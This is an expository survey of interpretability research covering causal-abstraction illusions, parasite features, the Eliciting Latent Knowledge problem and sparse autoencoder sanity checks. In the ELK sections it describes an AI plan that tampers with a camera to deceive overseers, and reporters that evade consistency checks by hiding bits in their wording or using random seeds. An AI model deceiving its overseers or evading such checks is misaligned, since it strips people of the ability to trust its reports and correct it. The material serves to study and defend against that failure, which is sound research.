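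The swap activates a dormant direction through a difference that the network does not otherwise use. This seems to show that v represents the concept, although the network itself never connects that difference to the dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside a transformer's MLP layers, which have many directions that later layers do not use. In the indirect object task, distributed alignment search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

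The illusory direction and a genuine one are both single directions in the same space, so they are equally simple, and no penalty on parameters or rank could distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which a transformer's layers add their results. They confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model computes its answer, so they don't conclude that the method is useless.

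Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a result isn't false just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. A network's representation of a concept may lie partly along such directions, so rejecting all of them would also reject real findings. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but it is less convincing in the two-activation example, because there the second activation doesn't differ between the inputs until the swap changes it.

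*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such illusions as part of a wider problem, in which swaps produce activations that the network doesn't normally produce. Some of these changes are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate hidden pathways, so the output depends on behaviour the network doesn't normally show.

### Parasite features

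An illusion can also combine two directions that the network does use, but for unrelated purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that chooses a verb's number from the subject's gender. It continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English does this, but a model may have one direction that separates sentences by gender and another that shifts its output between singular and plural verbs. A map that connects the two makes the model appear to follow the rule.

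Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make this connection if the activations are separated well enough. Suppose the map turns each unit of difference in gender into k units of movement towards singular or plural. It must satisfy two conditions:

- A swap between genders must move the activations far enough to change the verb.
- A swap within a gender must not change the verb by accident.

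For example, suppose masculine subjects have values between −1.1 and −0.9 along the gender direction, and feminine subjects have values between 0.9 and 1.1. Along the verb direction, all the sentences start between −2 and −1.5. Values below −1 produce a singular verb, and values above 1 produce a plural one. A swap between genders changes the gender value by at least 1.8 and must move the verb value by up to 3, from −2 to 1, so k must be more than 3/1.8 ≈ 1.7. A swap within a gender changes the gender value by at most 0.2 and must move the verb value by less than 0.5 to keep it below −1, so k must be below 2.5. A map with k = 2 meets both conditions.

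A rotation would fail here. If the two directions are perpendicular and the inputs differ only in gender, swapping along a direction between them, at an angle θ to one of them, gives k = cos θ sin θ, which is never more than 1/2. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove, under stricter assumptions, that rotations can still produce parasite features when the geometry is more favourable.

The experiments used rotations followed by a linear map on only two coordinates, which adds just a two-by-two matrix. With the language model Pythia-1B, rotations alone had some effect on the false gender rule, but the slightly larger family of maps had strong effects across the model's layers.

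The false rule pairs a concept with an unrelated output, so it works like a control task for interventions. If a map can make such a rule appear true, a high score for a plausible rule is weaker evidence for that rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues report that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already applied control tasks to causal abstraction methods in 2024.

A more worrying case involved a plausible algorithm, addition with carrying. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, carry a 1 and add it to the tens. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that records whether there is a 1 to carry. If such a variable exists, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They failed to find the variable with rotations but succeeded with the slightly larger family of maps.

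Further tests suggest that the map itself created the connection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved inputs to different points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one in their position along one diagonal, but the change in the answer depended on position along the other. The same test on a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, showed that the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

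The same carry direction could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry variable should not do. Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The removal result is less decisive because a network can sometimes compensate for the loss of a part. The model may still represent the carry in a non-linear form that these maps can't capture.

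Parasite features are a problem for any approach that only penalizes complexity. The map is short and works on new inputs, and both directions contain real information about the network. As expected from the counting argument, the good fit is not a coincidence. The map adds the connection between the two directions, which takes very few bits to describe.

### Restricting which parts a map may mix

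Another approach is to limit which coordinates a map can combine. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider representations already divided into blocks of coordinates, one for each concept. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks only if it transforms each block separately and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. The transformation within a block can be any invertible function, however complex.

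They use an exclusive or to show what goes wrong when a map mixes blocks. Suppose two concepts have the values x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and the new coordinates are

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂

y₂ = x₂

Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the intervention no longer sets one coordinate to a fixed value. The new coordinates contain the same information but no longer represent the concepts separately, so reading the first concept also requires both coordinates.

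The theorem concerns maps that preserve all abstractions, so a map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. To use the theorem to restrict maps, researchers would need to find the blocks before choosing an algorithm to look for, so that they couldn't tailor the blocks to it. Some training methods can recover suitable blocks under certain assumptions. Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea in a small experiment with artificial data. They transferred interventions between separately trained networks, and the interventions had approximately the same effects. The restriction also depends on what each block contains. If a single block keeps all the information about the input, a sufficiently complex map within that block can still compute the concept itself.

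## Translating an AI's model of the world into human terms

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answer for every test input, such as the state of the Othello board, the grammar of a sentence or the sum of two numbers. But people will also want to ask AI systems about things they can't check, and a map that fits every answer they can check may be wrong about the rest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) and argue that the wrong map may be simpler than the right one.

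### The guarded diamond

Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating the building's machinery. The AI's main part is a predictor, a model that takes a video of the room and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences, people judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they have to judge them by the video alone.

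Some sequences protect the diamond. Others might let a thief take it and leave a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, so people would approve of both. But a predictor that forecasts the second video correctly must have represented the screen in some form, or it would have forecast an empty pedestal. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report facts, such as the screen's presence, that it has worked out but that don't appear in its output. Christiano and colleagues consider how to train a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internals.

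To make the problem precise, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both the predictor and people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Inference means calculating probabilities for some variables given the values of others. The two nets may divide up the world differently. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". Ontology identification is the task of finding how the two sets of variables correspond.

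A reporter could answer questions in two ways. It could be a direct translator, which finds the points where the predictor's model places the diamond and converts them into the person's categories. Or it could be a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
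|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include only cases like the first two, where people are sure of the answer. Both reporters get all of these right, so the data doesn't favour either one. If someone labelled the third case by watching the video, they would label it "yes", and the direct translator would lose points for its correct answer.

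The truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers also worked on Spanish–English translations, but this doesn't show which kind of map a network would learn. People know the answers to both kinds of question, so a probe for what people believe could have scored just as well.

### Better training answers

One way to separate the two reporters is to collect correct answers for cases that would fool an observer. Christiano and colleagues first suggest having a person operate the vault, try to deceive other people and then label the result. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer. A reporter that simulates a more patient person, who checks all 100 flaws, will be right in every case of this kind, but it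 will still miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to people.

AI assistants might teach people the physics that a predictor uses, but explaining a discovery to people may take far more computation than training a network to use it. If the whole method has to use about as much computation as training the predictor, the predictor may still rely on facts that nobody has had time to learn.

A third idea, imitative generalization, is to search directly for the changes to people's own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the model that predicts best might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond", and people could then use it to label only the video. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better answers aren't enough, and that training must also favour the direct translator because of how it works inside.

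"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests each idea as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a possible world in which the method produces a bad reporter. One such world is enough to reject the method. The standard is this strict because a method that works on present systems might fail on much more capable ones with little warning. The counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

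### When the true map is the longer one

A penalty on complexity may favour the truth less as the predictor grows. The direct translator, which answers truthfully, only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. At first this seems simpler than the human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason about the world. But that model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the translation may keep growing. If the predictor works with atoms instead of solid objects, for example, the translator needs a longer definition of "person" to count the people in a room.

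Christiano and colleagues make this more exact with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Some patterns of cells move across the grid like objects. Suppose the predictor tracks single cells, while people see only the number of living cells in each large region and think in terms of objects.

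The direct translator needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that makes up an object to determine whether that object is at a given place. The human simulator needs only the rules people use for objects, such as how fast each kind moves. As objects get larger, the description of the patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the description of the rules grows more slowly.

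Suppose people recognize five kinds of object, each fitting in a box of n cells. Describing each kind's pattern takes one bit per cell, so the translator needs 5n bits. Suppose also that the simulator needs 2,000 bits for the rules and 5 log₂ n bits for the sizes of the objects. The translator then needs fewer bits when n is 408 or less, and the simulator needs fewer when n is larger.

| Cells per object | Direct translator, bits | Human simulator, bits |
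|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 2,023 |
| 409 | 2,045 | 2,043 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,050 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 2,066 |

A penalty on length selects the direct translator up to 408 cells and the human simulator from 409 on, with the gap in length widening as cells are added. The constants are invented, but any others would also give a crossover, as long as the patterns have no regularities that allow a shorter description.

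The counting argument can't rule out the human simulator, because the simulator's fit to the labels isn't a coincidence. It reads the forecast video, which is really present in the predictor, and reproduces the process that generated the labels.

Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for each question. A translator for one question needs to define only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of its model of human reasoning. In the example, a translator for a single kind of object would need n bits instead of 5n. This moves the crossover to about 2,000 cells but doesn't remove it.

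### Mistakes in the training answers

So far the example has assumed that every training answer is correct. People also make systematic mistakes, and a human simulator can predict them. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong in ways the simulator can predict. If we measure total description length, which includes the labels, the direct translator has to pay for these exceptions. With an error rate p of 0.001, the cost per label is

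−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.0114 bits

or about 1,141 bits for the whole set. The simulator pays nothing, so the crossover falls from 409 cells to 180. With a million labels and the same error rate, the exceptions cost about 11,400 bits. The simulator then has the shorter total even when the objects are tiny. More data helped to expose lookup tables, but here it makes the problem worse, because the number of mistakes grows with the data while the simulator stays the same size. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, would cost both reporters the same.

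Christiano and colleagues treat mistakes as a secondary problem. If training would choose the direct translator with perfect labels, it will also tolerate some errors. With 25 cells per object, for instance, the translator's lead of 1,898 bits would be enough to cover about 180 predictable mistakes in 100,000 labels. They also suggest ways to reduce the number of mistakes that count:

- Penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better.
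- Train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong, and leave out the cases that become doubtful.
- Find the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour and check them again.

None of these measures would help once the translator is the longer map even with perfect labels.

### Penalties on how the reporter computes

A human simulator has to run inference over a model of the whole scene to answer even one question. The direct translator could look up the answer, since the predictor has already done the inference. A penalty on running time might therefore favor the direct translator. The counterexample is again a very large predictor. If it has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question may require reading a great many of them, which could take longer than simulating a person.

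The penalty would work if the training cases included problems that the predictor has already solved but that are slow to solve in the human model. An encrypted message would not be a suitable case, because neither the predictor nor the simulator could decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that suitable cases exist, and they consider this approach more promising than a penalty on size.

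Another penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the activations the reporter reads. The predictor produces the forecast video last, so a reporter that needs the video depends on all the steps before it. The direct translator needs only the steps up to the one that locates the diamond. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, so that a reporter can't avoid the penalty by redoing the predictor's work.

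Suppose the predictor establishes after 40 units of computation that a thief has disabled the camera without leaving any clue, after 70 units that the thief takes the diamond, and after 100 units what the final video shows. The direct translator needs 70 units and the human simulator needs 100. But a third reporter could stop once it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It answers "yes" after 40 units, before the predictor has established whether the diamond is stolen. In training, where what people believe is true, this reporter gives correct answers with less computation than the direct translator.

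### Making the reporter's bits do double duty

A direct translator works only with the predictor it was made for. If it checks for the diamond by comparing the 38th and 187th variables, it produces nonsense for a predictor that stores something else there. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.

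The justification is that a translator contains information about the predictor, so its bits can help to describe both. Suppose that a predictor takes 50,000 bits to describe, a translator 5,000 and a simulator 2,050. If having the translator's description shortens the predictor's by 4,000 bits, the two together take 51,000 bits. The predictor and simulator together take 52,050, so the penalty favors the translator even though it is longer than the simulator.

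This fails when the predictor is large but has a short description. A predictor for the Game of Life may track millions of cells, but the same few rules apply to all of them, so a translator can save almost nothing. A false reporter could include a copy of the rules, check that the predictor follows them, and give nonsense answers if it doesn't. It would then work with only one predictor, just as the translator does.

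A realistic predictor can't be quite so short because it must also describe the starting state of the world, including the people in it. But a human simulator would be as helpful as a translator in describing those people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this complication makes the method work, but they consider the question open.

### Checking answers against each other

People could also look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose that some harmless-looking feature of the AI's actions makes tampering with the camera likely, and only the predictor has learned this. When the feature is present, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and real protection of the diamond 1%. The diamond therefore appears safe on video in about half of these cases. People think tampering and protection each have a probability of 1%.

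When the video shows the diamond in place, the human simulator infers that one of the two events probably happened and assigns each a probability of about 50%. It assigns only 0.5% to both together, because either is enough to explain the video. Across all cases with the feature, the simulator reports tampering in about 25%, protection in about 25% and both in only 0.25%. (The paper gives 0.5% for the last figure, which is the share among cases where the diamond looks safe.) If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's reports don't show this negative correlation, so penalizing it would favour the direct translator.

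A reporter could get around this check by finding suspicious pairs of answers and adjusting them. To do so, it has to identify where people's predictions are wrong. It might manage this without running the huge predictor many times, because a model twice the size of the human one might reveal most of the same errors, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample is far from conclusive. Some consistency check might still make honest translation the easiest way to pass.

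### Proposals from the prize round

The Alignment Research Center, where this work began, then offered prizes for new methods and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample for each family. Many proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary. If two worlds produce the same video, but one contains the real diamond and the other only a picture of it, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers and so varies more.

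But a false reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number used to generate random choices. Suppose people who see a certain video would think the diamond is 95% likely to be safe. The reporter can use some digits of the activations to say "no" in 5% of such cases. Its answers then depend on the predictor's internals, but in a way that has nothing to do with the diamond. In training, people are sure of the answers, so the random choice makes no difference.

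A stricter test rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations. In effect, this rewards answers that compress the predictor's state. Random answers help much less, but a reporter can hide information in its wording, for example by conveying three bits through its choice between eight ways of saying "yes".

Even if the reporter must give fixed, consistent answers, it can form a code by choosing its answers about the many facts the video leaves open. These may include whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that required this more elaborate counterexample, because it assumes that a reporter could construct such a code efficiently.

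Other proposals compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, keeping only what is needed to answer a set of questions. The aim is to leave too little information to work out what people will see. But a compressor could simulate a person and then store only that person's beliefs, which might take less space than the truth because they leave out everything people don't understand. The simplest such compressor would have to go through every possible world, so the Alignment Research Center is unsure whether this counterexample is feasible.

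Other proposals use different properties of the two reporters.

| Proposal | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Penalize large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly | A predictor that stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Penalize the reporter for reading many activations | Cases where fewer activations settle what people will believe than what is true |
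| Penalize reporters that are easy to turn into models of human behaviour | A human simulator in scrambled code that nobody can adapt |
| Edit the predictor's state until an answer changes, rerun the predictor and check that the other answers make sense | A reporter that reads the edit as a coded instruction and simulates what a person would say about the altered situation |

The last proposal resembles the interchange interventions used to test alignment maps and has a similar weakness. The edit produces a sensible result only because the reporter connects the edit to that result.

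Nearly all these counterexamples assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Probing results give some evidence about whether that is true of real networks. Othello-GPT had a short and accurate map to the board once the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". If larger models also represent the world in terms close to human ones, translation may stay simple and fast. But people understand Othello completely, so that result gives little evidence about a predictor that relies on facts no person knows.

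In practice, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. One direct translator among them would then be enough to catch it. The method fails if training rewards some reporters for raising alarms, since every plan might then look suspicious.

### Charging only for what the predictor lacks

The human simulator is equally complex with every predictor, so a penalty on the reporter's complexity alone will select it whenever the predictor is so alien that translation requires a more complex reporter. An alternative is to measure the reporter's complexity relative to the predictor, as the number of bits needed to describe the reporter to someone who already has the predictor.

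Suppose a Game of Life predictor with a million internal variables already recognizes the five patterns of 10,000 cells, because this speeds up its forecasts. The translator then only has to identify five variables, at about 20 bits each, instead of describing the patterns, so its length falls from 50,000 bits to about 100. The simulator would need 2,066 bits if it had to contain its own model of human reasoning.

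However, the simulator's penalty may also shrink. A predictor that forecasts videos with people in them probably contains a good model of how people think, and the simulator can reuse that model with few extra bits. Christiano and colleagues consider such reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. Relative complexity removes the disadvantage that a large predictor gives the translator, but it doesn't ensure that the translator has the lower penalty. It also helps only if the predictor has computed something close to the human concept. If the predictor tracks only single cells, the translator still needs all 50,000 bits.

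Paul Christiano has expressed the hope that there is a limit to the translator's complexity. If the predictor "knows" only what it uses to make better forecasts, a translator shouldn't have to be more complex than the relevant part of the predictor plus an amount that depends only on the human model:

complexity of translator ≤ complexity of predictor + constant for the human model

Training the predictor and translator together would then not be much harder than training the predictor alone. But while this limit keeps the translator feasible to train, it doesn't ensure that training would produce the translator rather than the human simulator. For example, a translator that always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity is well within the limit, but it will be more complex than the human simulator once the predictor is more than 1,000 times as complex as the simulator.

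Abram Demski, who proposed the editing test in the prize round, has argued that the problem is intractable if the translator can be arbitrarily complex. A plausible reason is that any training process searches only maps up to some size, and the translator might be larger. Others doubt that the predictor's complexity limits the translator's. A predictor might represent the position of the diamond and the walls of the vault without computing whether the diamond is inside, so the translator would have to do that calculation itself. This calculation is easy, but other questions may require much longer ones, and there is no limit to the questions people could ask.

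Defining knowledge by its use in forecasting causes another difficulty. Once a screen covers the camera, what happens behind it may no longer affect the video. If so, the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is under this definition, even though that is what people want to ask. A partial reply is that the screen itself affects the video. A reporter that revealed the screen would give people enough reason to reject the plan, even if it revealed nothing about the diamond.

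One could also require honest answers to only some questions. People can break any particular question down into simpler ones until they reach facts that the predictor represents directly, and the total work this takes gives an upper limit on the complexity of an honest answer. A reporter that had to be honest only about the diamond and a few related matters would then have finite complexity. Such a reporter is therefore possible, but this still doesn't ensure that training selects it.

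A proposal from the prize round trains a series of gradually larger predictors, with a reporter for each. It penalizes only the complexity of the changes from one reporter to the next, instead of complexity relative to the predictor. For a small predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter. If each later step is small, updating the translator should incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a human simulator.

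The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may start to use a second way of forecasting that has nothing in common with the first. For instance, a Game of Life predictor that worked with whole objects might begin to track single cells as well and average the two forecasts. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the reporter needs a complete new translation for it. If that translation takes 5,000 bits and a human simulator takes 2,050, training will add the simulator. The reporter will then answer honestly about facts stored in one form and report what a human would believe about facts stored in the other.

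### Whether the method could be automatic and safe

A more general argument questions whether any automatic method of ontology identification could be trustworthy. Suppose that a method receives a predictor and correct yes-or-no answers for a limited set of easy cases, and returns a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. These guarantees seem modest, but one could use the method repeatedly:

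1. Apply it to the easy cases and obtain a reporter.
2. Add the new cases where the reporter says "yes" to the easy set. The first guarantee ensures that these labels are correct.
3. Train a new predictor, perhaps on data from other sensors, and apply the method to the larger set.
4. Continue until no new cases appear.

If one can always find a predictor whose internals help with a further case, the process can stop only when it has found every case where the answer is "yes". A small set of easy answers would then determine how to apply the concept everywhere, including in situations where people would have to decide what they mean by it.

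Such decisions can depend on what people value. Suppose an AI surgeon could turn a dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because the molecules in its food would have the wrong handedness for its body. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm. If someone has labelled only ordinary dogs as healthy or sick, those labels contain no information about mirror images, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds. This gives some reason to suspect that no method can offer both guarantees, though nobody in the discussion had a formal proof.

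Some critics reply that generating more labels from the original answers adds no information, so it can't determine a new case that those answers don't. This agrees with the argument's conclusion but suggests that the guarantees were unreasonable from the start. Nobody can be completely certain about a new case, and small errors accumulate. If each round is right with an independent probability of 99%, the chance that 100 rounds are all right is about 37%.

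The repeated process may also continue forever without reaching every case. Suppose the task is to recognize essays about astrology, and the easy set contains only essays up to a certain length. A method could extend this set by removing one blank space from the end of a longer essay and classifying the rest. Each round would handle essays with one more blank space at the end, so both guarantees would hold every time, but the method would never learn anything about astrology. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a suitable new predictor is always available.

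A reporter could also decline to answer when a question becomes ambiguous, although recognizing such cases may require some knowledge of what people care about. The argument also depends on a stricter requirement than the one Christiano and colleagues set. They want correct answers only where the truth would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. They would accept either answer to whether the diamond was still the same one if someone had replaced its atoms one by one over many years, but they would require a "no" if a thief had swapped it for a fake and taken the original.

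## Feature dictionaries and language models as interpreters

A human simulator can mislead people because it uses its own model of human beliefs. Some common interpretability methods also use interpreters that have learned a great deal. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations using a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, and some language models learn to answer questions in English about another model's activations. With either method, part of a convincing interpretation may come from the interpreter rather than the network.

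### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction, as long as only a few are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a long list z that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder reconstructs the activations from the list:

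z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most values to zero. Each number in z belongs to one dictionary entry, and each entry has a direction, stored in W_dec. The decoder multiplies the directions of the active entries by their values and adds them up. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes active entries. Some versions instead limit how many entries can be active.

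The entries have no names, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". The map from activations to concepts therefore consists of the encoder and the labels. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries for 2,304 activations, so the encoder and decoder each contain about 170 million weights.

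Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without concept labels. Once it is trained, specifying one of the 73,728 entries in its dictionary takes only about 16 bits. In the counting argument's terms, the dictionary is a description language fixed in advance, so an entry that closely matches a concept over many examples is unlikely to do so by coincidence. But such a match doesn't show whether the entries are the network's own features or only a convenient way to rewrite its activations.

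### What sparsity leaves out

Researchers often judge how simple an autoencoder's output is by L₀, the average number of active entries. This measure has an absurd optimum, a lookup table with a separate entry for every possible text, where only one entry is active at a time.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length instead. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a network's activations. She sends him the decoder once and then, for each token, the numbers and values of the active entries. If the dictionary has D entries and each value takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

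L₀ (B + log₂ D)

The second term in the brackets penalizes large dictionaries, because identifying an active entry in them takes more bits. These are the bit counts for a layer of GPT-2 with B = 7 and texts of 128 tokens.

| What Alice sends | Active entries | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Output of a typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
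| One entry for each possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last case, but it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

The lookup table's description length is only 43% greater than the autoencoder's because the formula omits the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by noting that Alice sends the decoder only once, so the bits it adds per token become negligible with enough data. That is reasonable for the typical autoencoder. Its decoder has 19.2 million weights, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each, and it saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so the savings exceed the decoder's size after about 34,000 tokens. But the lookup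 table needs a new entry for each new text, so its decoder never becomes negligible.

Description length also gives a rule for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one entry for each and activate both when they occur together, or it can have three entries, "A only", "B only" and "both", of which at most one is active at a time. If we count only whether each entry is active, the averages per token are as follows.

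| A and B occur together | Active entries: two-entry dictionary | Active entries: three-entry dictionary | Bits: two-entry dictionary | Bits: three-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Sparsity favours the third entry in both cases, but description length favours it only when the features occur together often enough for the combination to be useful.

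Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Features in large dictionaries with few active entries resembled whole digits from the dataset, while those in small dictionaries resembled dots or fragments. The dictionary with the shortest code had features like pen strokes, which many digits share. The result is encouraging, but the images are simple and the researchers judged the features by eye.

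The formula measures how well a dictionary compresses activations. It doesn't count the labels that connect the entries to human concepts, and it would give a good score to any network whose activations compress well, even one that had learned nothing.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained-network baseline to autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

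- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- a control that runs the trained model on fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so that a word never looks the same twice

The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 entries sampled from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain words marked and judged from the label whether those words had activated the entry. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one.

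In the smallest Pythia model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew. In the largest model, their scores overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

The labels help explain why. One entry from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A network with random weights preserves the identity of each word, so an autoencoder can find entries for single words, and a language model can easily label them. Probes also relied on word identity when they memorized random labels for word types.

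Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, while in the random models it was usually lower and didn't grow in the same way. A wide spread alone doesn't distinguish the trained model, since the noise control had one too. But only the trained model had entries that responded to many different words and still matched their labels well.

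Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the procedure for writing and scoring labels. Earlier work on chess found a clear advantage for trained networks over random ones. This fits the explanation based on word identity, because a word often reveals its topic, while a single chess move rarely reveals the state of the board.

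The opposite experiment keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting weights and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move, but not far from where they started. The best results came close to those of fully trained autoencoders.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
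|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success in changing one fact but not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The reconstruction score of 0.79 comes from the milder version, which is a generous baseline because its directions could still learn a lot. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that has turned that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it. Training the directions matters for both reconstruction and editing, since fixing the decoder's directions in place lowered the reconstruction score to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

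An autoencoder with a fixed random decoder, however, matched a fully trained one at detecting a concept from a single entry, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of entries will match a concept by chance. But by the counting argument, choosing among 73,728 entries could give 70% accuracy on coin-toss labels for only about 140 examples, so entries that reach it on more examples must be related to the concept. The encoder was still trained, and the activations came from a trained network, so some entries probably detect the concept even though their decoder directions are random.

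A test on artificial data, where the right dictionary is known, gives stronger evidence that good scores can be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues built each example by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder tested reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth, which fixes the number of active entries for each example, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. Unlike these directions, real features are probably correlated, which the researchers expect to make recovery harder.

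### Penalizing the whole explanation

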